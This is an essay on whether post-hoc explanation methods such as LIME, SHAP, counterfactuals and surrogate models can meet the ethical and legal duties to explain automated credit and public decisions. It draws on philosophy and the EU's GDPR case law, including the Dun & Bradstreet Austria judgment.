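# Explaining automated decisions: what law, ethics and safety require, and whether post-hoc explanations can provide it

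## Automated decisions and the explanations made for them afterwards

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes or that rests heavily on a model's output. Banks use models to decide on loans, employers to sift job applications, universities to choose students, and courts to help with bail and sentencing. People who lose out often want the reasons, and sometimes the law obliges the decision-maker to give them. Some models are simple enough for a person to see the reasons directly. For the many that are not, the usual answer is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output and which usually only approximates what the model did. The question is whether a lender that owes someone its reasons can meet that duty with an approximation.

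The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States, briefly addressed post-hoc explanations in an endnote to its *Circular 2022-03* (2022). It wrote that these explanations "approximate models" and that creditors must still be able to validate their accuracy. Even a validated explanation is still an approximation, so someone has to decide what it should match and how closely. This problem existed before the circular and remains now that the bureau has withdrawn it, in May 2025.

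### Written rules and learned models

Long before software learned from data, it made decisions using rules that people had written. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example from MYCIN, an early medical program: if a bacterium is gram-negative and round, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. Anyone who doubted a diagnosis could read that rule and ask its author why it used those two conditions and that weight.

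The developers of a learned model do not write its decision rule themselves. To build a model that estimates the risk of a loan, for example, they gather the records of earlier borrowers (income, age, address, whether they repaid) and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs fit the records. Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the final values of the parameters, so they may not know what any one parameter contributes. Zednik treats this as a drawback that comes with an advantage, since a learning algorithm can find subtle patterns that no developer would have thought to write down.

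Even a small neural network can have hundreds of parameters. Wachter and colleagues built one to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and it had 941 weights, the usual kind of parameter in a network. Anyone who has the file can read the weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a paper on AI in mathematics, distinguishes inspecting from surveying. One can look up the value of every weight and still not understand what they do together. According to Zednik, even a good understanding of individual weights might not reveal what matters, because networks often form internal representations that don't correspond to any particular weight.

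*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) also distinguishes between not understanding the function a network has learned and not understanding how the network learned it. An applicant who asks why a lender turned her down needs an explanation of the function, while how the network learned it matters more to people who want to build a better network.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that people exaggerate how much technical complexity prevents lenders from making useful disclosures. The lender chose the model, so it controls how opaque the model is. A more readable model often performs only slightly worse, they say, though the loss varies from case to case. Even with an unreadable model, the lender can disclose what data it used and what it built the model to do. It therefore seems right to expect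 a lender that chose an unreadable model to explain what it gained by that choice.

### What the explanation is about

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its calculation from input to output. The standard example is a short decision tree, which sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions. The calculation itself is the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of the model, so it can differ from what the model actually calculates. How closely the two match is the explanation's fidelity, which takes some work to measure.

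"Interpretability" and "explainability" do not have settled definitions. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "interpretability" for how far a human can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for how far a human can get an answer to why the model produced a given output. They note that the United States standards body NIST uses the two words roughly the other way round. Anyone reading a policy that demands one or the other should first check how it defines the term.

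Explaining one decision also differs from explaining a whole model. The first kind of explanation is usually called "local" and the second "global". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that a refused customer wants a local explanation, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. Neither kind can be reliably derived from the other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an input can matter a great deal across all applicants and hardly at all for one of them, or the reverse. For instance, a model might rely heavily on mortgage arrears overall, but not when scoring students who have never had a mortgage. Most post-hoc methods are local because, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) explain in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, there is no general way to summarise everything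 that a complex model does.

### How four kinds of explanation are produced

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The software makes many copies of the case, drops some features from each, and runs every copy through the complex model. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The formula multiplies each of a few features by a number and adds up the results. Those numbers are the explanation, and they approximate how the model responds to small changes around this case, but can be badly wrong elsewhere. Even nearby, no linear formula will be faithful if the model's response bends sharply, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. They also think that complete faithfulness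 would often require a complete description of the model. The approximation can still be useful. In one of their examples, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts kept out of its training, and LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

SHAP starts from a different idea, that of sharing out credit. It is a feature attribution method: each input receives a number for its share in the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the arithmetic from the theory of cooperative games. One begins with the model's average output for a reference group, the people with whom the method compares the applicant. Then one switches the inputs, one at a time, from reference values to the applicant's own, and notes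 how far the output moves at each switch. Where inputs interact, the size of a move depends on what one has already switched, so one repeats the exercise for every possible order and takes the average. That average is the input's Shapley value. The starting average plus all the Shapley values equals the applicant's score:

score = average for the reference group + value of input 1 + value of input 2 + …

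Ten inputs can be put in 3,628,800 orders, so the software usually estimates the SHAP values from a sample or takes a shortcut. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, so the software may run the model on combinations that hardly any real person has, such as a high salary with no job. SHAP also approximates in a way that more computing would not fix, because it gives each input a single number. If a model awards points only when two conditions hold together, SHAP has to divide those points between them, although the model does not.

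Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with three properties: they sum to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger in every combination. Bordt and colleagues write that there is no mathematically unique way to say how much each input contributed. Both can be right, because the proof holds only once someone has accepted the additive form and the three properties and has decided what an "absent" input is, which in practice means choosing the reference group. The model does not determine these choices, so a lender has to make them. They matter in practice because SHAP and simpler measures of feature importance are the explanation methods that financial firms in the United Kingdom use most, according to a survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues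 cite.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to be different. In a well-known example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells him that he would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The software finds such explanations by holding the model fixed and varying the inputs until it finds the point closest to the real applicant that gives the desired output. The result depends on how closeness is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs. When they used a cruder measure on their law-school network, the search returned students with unrealistic grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

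Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered case and seeing whether the result changes. The claim that this is the *smallest* such change is approximate, because it depends on the chosen distance measure and on how thoroughly the software searched. A counterfactual also describes only one route to approval, and searching for the smallest change does not by itself ensure that the applicant could make it. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals.

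A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one across all its inputs, so that people can read the simple model instead. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use a decision tree trained on the complex model's outputs rather than on what happened to real people. Their program generates new cases that resemble the data, runs the complex model on each, and builds the tree one split at a time, generating more cases wherever it is about to add a branch. In one trial, they reduced a model of diabetes risk with 384 inputs to a tree of 31 nodes. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) describes the surrogate as an approximation of the model, which is itself an approximation of reality. A surrogate can therefore accurately imitate a model that is wrong.

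It is hard to imitate a whole model with a tree of 31 nodes. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes the trade-off. A surrogate too simple to match the whole model may match one region of it very well, so one can increase fidelity by using a more complicated surrogate or by covering a smaller region. The extracted tree also depends partly on chance. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and found that, on average, only 67% of the corresponding nodes agreed between any two of them, even with 20,000 generated cases for each estimate. The figure for an older method was 25%. The team tested how readable the trees were on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, which is reasonable for a tool aimed at data scientists but is little evidence of how well loan applicants would understand them.

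Bordt and colleagues raise a more basic objection to both feature attributions and counterfactuals. They call these explanations "vague approximations" and doubt that there is anything definite for them to approximate. They argue that a "true internal reason" for a particular output of a complicated function generally does not exist, and that even an expert who examined the model could not find one. The model's full calculation is definite, but a person who asks for reasons is asking for a short version of it, and there may be several defensible ones. If so, calling an explanation an approximation leaves out the most important fact about it, which is the question its maker chose to answer.

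### A small lending model

A made-up lender will serve as the example from here on. It records two facts about each applicant. A is 1 if debt payments are below 40% of income, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the credit history is at least two years long, and 0 otherwise. The lender then computes

score = 600 + 60A + 40B + 40AB

and lends to anyone who reaches 700. The last term adds 40 points only when A and B are both 1, so those points belong to neither input on its own. The applicant in the example has A = 0 and B = 0. Her score is 600, and the lender refuses her.

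| A: debt payments below 40% of income | B: history of at least two years | Score | Outcome | Share of past applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 (the applicant) | refusal | none |
| 1 | 0 | 660 | refusal | none |
| 0 | 1 | 640 | refusal | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 740 | loan | 30% |

Explaining this lender's decisions does not require LIME or SHAP. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and this lender could print its formula on the refusal letter. The formula stands in for a model with hundreds of inputs that no one can read. Because the whole formula is known, a reader can check what any explanation of it gets right, which a person holding a real refusal letter cannot do. The past applicants matter because they are an obvious reference group, and the choice of reference group affects which reasons the lender states, as the American rules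 on credit refusals will show.

Whoever has to give or judge an explanation should start with its purpose and any legal duty. A person who wants to contest a refusal, a person who wants to qualify next year and a regulator examining the whole model each need different information. Once the purpose and duty are clear, it makes sense to choose a method, produce the explanation and check it against the model, because an explanation can read well and be false. The next step is to ask whether the purpose calls for other evidence, as it sometimes does. Wachter and colleagues support counterfactual explanations, for example, but expect statistics over many decisions to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions.

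## Why a person is owed an explanation

Wachter and colleagues gave explanations three aims: to help a person understand a decision, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what she could change to get a different one. Political philosophers have added aims that concern the institution more than the person, chiefly making those who hold power answer for it. An explanation that serves one of these aims can be useless for another. For example, a list of the data a lender used may be enough for an applicant to spot a mistake in her file, but she can't use it to judge whether the lender's policy is reasonable.

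### Causes and justifications

Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want a causal explanation, which is an account of what produced the decision, or a justification, which gives reasons to think the decision right. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, illustrates the difference with a chess player who makes a move because it will leave the board looking nicely balanced. The move happens to be the best available. The player's taste for balance explains the move but doesn't justify it. The move is justified by its strength, which played no part in the player's choice. Robbins doubts that anyone should take this player's advice on the next move.

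The made-up lender could also give a causal explanation without a good reason, or a good reason that isn't the causal explanation. If it prints its formula on the refusal letter, the applicant has a complete and accurate causal explanation, but she still doesn't know why the line should be at 40% of income. If people above that line repay just as reliably as people below it, the explanation is still accurate, but the lender has no good reason for the rule. Now suppose the lender writes instead that it refused her because she has no savings. That might be a sound reason for refusing a loan, but the model has no input for savings, so they cannot have affected her score. If she believes the letter and saves for a year but changes nothing else, she will score 600 again.

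A careful loan officer can often answer both questions at once, because her reasons for thinking the refusal right are also what led her to refuse. With a learned model, the two answers don't coincide in this way, because nobody chose its parameter values for reasons that could be good or bad. Taylor argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that asking for reasons treats whatever made the decision as a rational being. In a passage reproduced on the blog downes.ca, Taylor compares this to asking a cloud to explain why it rained. That seems right about the model, but the applicant can also ask the lender, and the people who run it had, or should have had, reasons for adopting the model.

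### Understanding, planning and recourse

The aim of understanding needs a stricter test than whether a person feels that she understands, since she can feel that after reading almost anything. A better test is whether she can now predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. Buijsman (2026) says in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that most philosophical accounts of explanation imply something like this. In the experiments Buijsman reviews, people who saw feature attributions or counterfactuals, the usual methods, were no better at predicting a system's outputs for new inputs. The made-up applicant could easily go wrong in the same way. If she reads that her debts were the main reason for the refusal, she may well infer that lower debts would get her the loan, when in fact they would only take her to 660.

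*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people are owed explanations because without them they lose the capacity for "informed self-advocacy", which includes putting their interests to those who make the rules, planning their lives around the rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. Washington, D.C., for example, introduced a model in its schools to identify poorly performing teachers, some of whom the city then dismissed. The dismissed teachers could find nobody able to tell them why. Self-advocacy matters most where an institution is hierarchical and people cannot realistically avoid it. Vredenburgh also applies the argument to bureaucracies without computers, which can fail people in the same way. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, draws a similar conclusion from people's interest in shaping their lives according to their own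 goals.

To help people plan, Vredenburgh wants explanations that outline the lender's rules and what generally causes borrowers to repay, rather than how the model processed a person's own file. People can use this knowledge to become more reliable borrowers, while learning which signals the model picks up may lead them to acquire only the signals. This suits someone planning years ahead but is less useful to someone who needs a loan soon, because the model may not reward the things that make people repay. In a talk announced by PhilTech Talks, Vredenburgh accepts that in consumer lending the model is the right thing to explain, because credit is so useful to people.

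Recourse is a change the person can actually make that would reverse the decision. If an applicant does what the lender tells her and nothing else changes, she must get the loan. The made-up lender would therefore have to tell her to change both A and B, since neither is enough alone. Even a true account of a foolish rule can give her recourse, provided that the lender still applies the rule when she comes back.

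Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks it is a problem that counterfactuals don't address whether the rule is justified. A counterfactual gives a person more power to get what she wants, but it also gives the institution more power over her, because she has to take the advice on trust and may have little choice about following it. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents could follow every instruction without learning whether any of it was reasonable. Pamuk concedes that correct instructions help people get what they want, so this is hardly a reason to withhold them, but it is a reason to give people more than instructions.

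### Contesting a decision

A decision can be wrong because of faulty data, missing information or bad reasoning, and the explanation a person needs depends on which of these she suspects. Suppose the made-up lender has overlooked a four-year-old account, so that B should be 1. The applicant can find this out just by seeing the data. Correcting B raises her score to 640, but the lender still refuses her. If she now wants to argue that the two-year cut-off is arbitrary, or that 640 should be enough, she needs to know the rule and the lender's grounds for it. Buijsman sees no good alternative to explanation for such challenges, because a person cannot make a counter-argument without knowing what led to the decision.

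Even then she may be unable to use what she learns. Robbins points out that an applicant who is told her debt-to-income ratio counted against her usually can't tell whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, though someone who knows lending could. Vredenburgh makes a similar point with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, was qualified for them, and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score, on the personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most people in his position don't have a parent with legal training. Vredenburgh therefore thinks people need to know both that a feature counted and why it is supposed to matter, and need free access to experts and advocates.

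An explanation of how a system works in general is sometimes enough, even if it doesn't cover the person's own case. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm for detecting overpaid welfare benefits, which assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. People with seasonal work, who earned much more in some fortnights than in others, received notices for debts they did not owe. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had produced their own notice. This worked because the rule itself had a simple flaw. A general description of the method would not have revealed an error in one person's record, such as a misfiled document.

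### Legitimacy and accountability

Public bodies have a further reason to explain themselves, because they can make people obey. The political philosopher Seth Lazar holds that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* calls this a "publicity requirement". As Buijsman reads Lazar, even a system with the best possible results would fall short if it left the people under it without any check on its power. According to Pamuk, Maclure also argues that democratic legitimacy requires explanations. Pamuk also discusses Binns, who draws on the tradition of public reason, in which officials must justify power on grounds that no citizen could reasonably reject.

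Pamuk finds this last standard too remote from politics, because citizens passively receive a justification that philosophers have already approved for them. Pamuk thinks officials should defend a system in public, with partisan reasons if they like, and citizens should be able to reject the defence and punish those responsible. The main example is the algorithm the British government used to assign A-level grades after cancelling the exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. The algorithm drew on each school's past results and on students' rankings within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest downward adjustments.

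According to Pamuk, the algorithm met Lazar's criteria because it had proper authorisation, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. Telling a student which ranking would have earned her a better grade would not have revealed what was wrong. The public could judge the system because the government had stated its aims of limiting grade inflation and keeping to past averages, and people could connect those aims to the schools that lost out. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned.

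This case was fairly easy, as Pamuk acknowledges, because people had written the algorithm's rules. With a learned model, officials might be unable to say why a particular input matters. Pamuk argues that they should still justify what they told the system to optimise, how well it does that, and which groups gain or lose. Publishing technical material is no substitute for that justification. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about its child-welfare risk tool, sharing data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased, and Pamuk complains that officials have never publicly defended the trade-offs they made.

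The table sets out what each purpose requires.

| Purpose | Kind of explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Causal | Can the person predict what the model would do in a slightly different case? |
| Planning | Causal, in general terms | Do people who follow the stated rules usually improve their prospects? |
| Recourse | Causal | If she makes the stated changes and nothing else changes, does the decision reverse? |
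| Contesting | Causal to find an error, justification to dispute the rule | Could she, or an expert acting for her, use it to find a mistake or challenge a reason? |
| Legitimacy of public power | Justification | Can the public learn the rules and aims of the system and judge them? |
| Accountability | Justification, with the names of those who chose | Can people tell who made which choice, and make them defend it? |

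Post-hoc methods can explain only what caused a decision. A SHAP value may measure exactly how much a feature contributed to a model's output, but that is no reason to think anyone should be using the model.

### Whether there is a right at all

Explanations can be useful without anyone having a right to them. On Vredenburgh's account, a right must protect a weighty interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably reject. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that most explanations do not meet this standard. They consider a right to have a single bureaucratic decision explained, a right to an account of the whole automated system, and a right based on public reason. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way than the alternatives to secure the good it is meant to protect. They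 accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

The point about rarity is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows beforehand which decisions are unjustified. If only an explanation would expose them, institutions will have to explain many sound decisions to find a few bad ones. The point about better alternatives is harder to answer. Wachter and colleagues already look to statistics to uncover systematic bias, and a person who reviews the file again may correct an individual error faster than any account of the model would. Vredenburgh agrees that an explanation is no use without an appeals process, but adds that people also need to know whether they should appeal.

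An explanation must be true and intelligible, but a full account of a complex model may not be intelligible to anyone. As a compromise, Vredenburgh accepts high-level rules, including those of a global surrogate, even if they are only approximately true. But where the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, the right to explanation forbids opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. Approximate rules may be good enough for debating a policy, but they are riskier as a guide for applicants seeking recourse, because a surrogate that agrees with the model for 95% of applicants can mislead the other 5%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

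Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) argue against a general right to explanation because insisting on full explanations would make some decisions worse. An explanation that people can use to advocate for themselves must be true and open to independent checking. They argue that these requirements conflict with accurate decisions whenever decision-makers have to discover the right criteria and cannot set them in advance. They would still require such explanations in some cases, for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) bases the right itself on trust. Cordasco and Véliz's objection probably applies less to a lender, which can say in advance that it wants borrowers who repay, than to a committee choosing a chief executive.

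In the PhilTech Talks abstract, Vredenburgh suggests that a right to explanation may be objectionably inegalitarian in consumer credit. This is plausible if people with time and spare money can most easily act on what they learn, and free advisers would only partly offset that advantage.

Robbins objects instead that the demand for explanation has the wrong target. A decision needs explaining because of the harm it can do, whoever or whatever makes it. A bank whose model blocks a card on suspicion of fraud owes little explanation, since the customer can confirm the payment. A refused loan does need explaining, and Robbins concludes that machine learning should not be used for that decision. Robbins argues that an explainable model would not help, because anyone able to check its explanations would already know which considerations are acceptable, and so could write the rules by hand. That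 last step does not always hold, because a lender may know that debt and credit history are acceptable considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. Records of past loans are a good way to find those weights.

Sorting decisions before choosing a model still seems a good idea. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose model approves the clear claims and passes the rest to employees, who examine them without its help. Every refusal then comes from a person who can explain it, and the model can remain opaque.

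Others, particularly in medicine, hold that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. Buijsman replies that accurate outputs do not guarantee good decisions when people have to act on them. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of a model. Recruiters with an 85% accurate model put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. It is less clear that explanations would have helped. In the experiments Buijsman cites, feature attributions and counterfactuals made little or no difference to performance, but explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check improved it.

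### Whether machines face a double standard

People are not good at explaining themselves either. They often decide first and find reasons afterwards. A. J. London, whose argument Buijsman reports, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people. Karlan and Kugelberg also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies elsewhere.

One reply is that a person's stated reasons are useful even when they don't accurately describe how the person decided. Buijsman observes that other people can judge the reasons and decide whether to agree. Vredenburgh cites two justifications in British common law for making officials give reasons: the reasons indicate how the official is likely to decide in future, and they show the person affected whether she has grounds for appeal. For example, an official might refuse a residence permit in a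 letter saying that the applicant spent too long abroad. Even if the official thought of this reason only after deciding, a tribunal can ask whether absence is a lawful ground for refusal and whether the applicant was in fact away. The next applicant can point to the letter and ask for the same treatment.

All this depends on someone keeping the letter, comparing cases and having the power to overturn decisions. Without such a person, the official can find a new reason for every refusal. An institution could also bind itself to its explanations of a model. If the made-up lender told the applicant that her debts were the reason, it could treat that as a commitment and lend to her once A = 1, although she would score only 660. It cannot honour the letter and also leave the decision to the model, because the model will calculate 660 whatever the letter said. An official who takes her own earlier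 reasons seriously can decide differently next time, but a model has to be overruled or changed by somebody else.

Binding reasons do not serve every purpose either. An official may be unaware of her own prejudice, so a tribunal can approve the reason she gives while the prejudice goes on affecting her decisions. Vredenburgh notes that American discrimination law looks for statistical patterns because motives are so hard to detect in a single case. For recourse, officials should be judged no more leniently than models, because an applicant who acts on a false reason for a year loses that year whether the reason came from an official or from software. Officials' reasons are more useful for contesting a decision or holding its maker to account, but only where a reviewer can hold officials to what they wrote. A lender that wants its explanations of a model to have the same standing would have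 to promise applicants that it will honour them.

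## What European law asks an explanation to contain

European Union law already requires lenders to give an explanation to many of the people they refuse. This duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The AI Act and a new directive on consumer credit add further duties. These laws cover different decisions and require different things, so a lender first has to work out which apply.

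### Which decisions the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A lender therefore has to ask whether a person had a real part in the decision and how serious its effect is.

*SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, illustrates how hard it can be to say who made a decision. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and passes the scores to lenders. After it sent a lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. Those customers generally don't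 know how SCHUFA calculates a score, so if SCHUFA were right, nobody would have both owed OQ an explanation and been able to give one.

The Court closed the gap by treating the score as the decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The judgment doesn't specify how often lenders must follow the score for it to count as the decision. A bank that claims its staff decide should probably record how often they depart from the score.

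The effect doesn't have to be dramatic. A recital (a paragraph of the regulation's preamble) gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically, and the leading case on explanation concerns a €10-a-month phone contract. The made-up lender's refusals fall under Article 22 if nobody reviews them.

The Court reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards.

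### The old dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Recital 71 includes an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have, but a recital can only help a court interpret an article and doesn't create a duty by itself. The binding safeguards listed in Article 22(3) don't include explanation. Article 15(1)(h) does require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision if they ask for it. This could mean how the system works in general, or why it produced a particular person's result.

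*European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2017) interpreted the regulation as creating such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that people could learn how the system works in general, but had no right to the reasons for a particular decision. They pointed to the gap between the recital and the article. They also noted that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase about logic for information that companies must provide when they collect the data, before they make any decision.

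Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought this reading too narrow. They argued that information is meaningful if it lets the person use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be neatly separated from explaining the decision, since someone who knows the system's logic and her own data can often work out why she got her result.

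In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter in favour of Selbst and Powles. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand what led to it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were correct that Article 22(3) doesn't mention explanation, but the Court based the right on Article 15 and used the recital only as support.

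### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known in the case as CK, because an automated credit assessment had found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, had carried out the assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more than it already had.

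The company had told CK her score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient. The ruling became final, but when CK tried to have it enforced, the City Council of Vienna refused. The council said the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing further since the ruling. CK then challenged the refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court.

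More seriously, that court noticed that the information CK had received, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month. The information might therefore have explained a result that nobody had used.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

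The Court first compared the wording of the regulation in several of its equally official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words closer to "useful" where the English has "meaningful", and the Romanian uses one closer to "relevant". The Court treated these senses as complementary. The Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". The Court concluded that a company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result.

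Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of its system does not excuse a company. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that she must understand how the company used them. This seems a fair summary, since it is hard to describe a procedure without saying what it does with the data.

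The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Russell in 2017, soon after arguing that the law did not require explanations of individual decisions. The Court gave this kind of explanation only as an example, and left the Vienna court to judge whether it would be enough in CK's case.

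On the two conflicting results, the Court said that CK could use her right of access to obtain the profile made for the phone operator if the company had failed to give it to her. If that profile differed from the result she had received, the company would also have to explain the difference. The Court of Justice interprets EU law but doesn't decide the dispute, so the court in Vienna still had to establish the facts.

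The made-up lender could meet the standard in a few sentences. It could tell the applicant that it used two facts, the share of her income that goes on debt payments and the length of her credit history, and that she scored 600 when she needed 700. It could add that she would have scored 660 if her debt payments were below 40% of her income, 640 if her credit history were at least two years long, and 740 if both were true. This explanation would be completely accurate. A lender whose model has hundreds of inputs cannot list every combination, so it has to choose what to include.

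### Whether an approximation describes what the company "actually applied"

The judgment does not address post-hoc explanations. The company was unwilling to explain its scoring system to CK, but the expert in Vienna had asked for a formula and a table of values, which suggests that someone could have understood the system if given access. Courts have not yet decided what "actually applied" means when a company is willing to explain its model but cannot interpret it.

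On a strict reading, a surrogate would not qualify, because the lender would be describing a different model from the one it applied. Suppose the made-up lender could not read its own formula and fitted a surrogate to the records of its past applicants. All of them had a credit history of at least two years, so the rule "lend if debt payments are below 40% of income" reproduces every outcome and has perfect fidelity on those records. But it would mislead the applicant, because it leaves out her credit history, and she would still be 40 points short if she reduced her debts. A letter based on the surrogate would be short and clear, as the statement about equal weighting was, but it would not describe how the lender reached its decision.

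There is also a good argument for a looser reading. The Court rejected both the complex formula and the full list of steps, the most complete descriptions a company could give, so every lawful explanation of a complicated model has to leave something out. If the law rejected every simplification, a company with such a model could not comply. "Principles" is also a looser word than "calculation", and the Court relied on official guidelines under which a company should find simple ways to explain the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it.

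The looser reading is convincing about omissions, but it doesn't excuse false statements. A lender can leave out dozens of inputs that made no difference to a refusal and still accurately describe the ones that did, but telling the applicant that lower debts would have secured the loan is false if the model would have refused anyway. The safest use of a post-hoc method is therefore to find possible reasons for the refusal letter, which the lender then tests on the model. To test a counterfactual, the lender runs the altered case and checks whether the result changes. This test works even if Bordt and colleagues are right that the model contains no single true reason for its decision.

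A SHAP attribution is based on a comparison between the applicant and a reference group, which the lender may never have made when it decided. The lender can use SHAP values to help choose which inputs to mention, but presenting them as points the model deducted would be risky. A rule taken from a surrogate model needs testing on the applicant's own case and on the changes she might make.

The Court's remark on complexity implies that a lender is at fault if it cannot explain a refusal both briefly and truthfully, since it could have used a simpler model or had a person make the decision.

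### Checking the explanation, and trade secrets

An accurate explanation is of little use to someone who has good reason to distrust the company and cannot check what it says. Jean Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union in CK's case, wanted the person to be able to confirm for herself that the method and criteria had an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" with the result. He also thought the company should describe how it weighted the criteria, and suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases might help people understand their own.

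The Court did not repeat this test. It said that people can check whether their personal data are correct, but it based this on a different part of Article 15. The judgment therefore clearly requires a true explanation, but is much less clear about who may check whether it is true. This omission is serious for post-hoc explanations, because an applicant who has only a letter cannot test the explanation by rerunning the model with different inputs.

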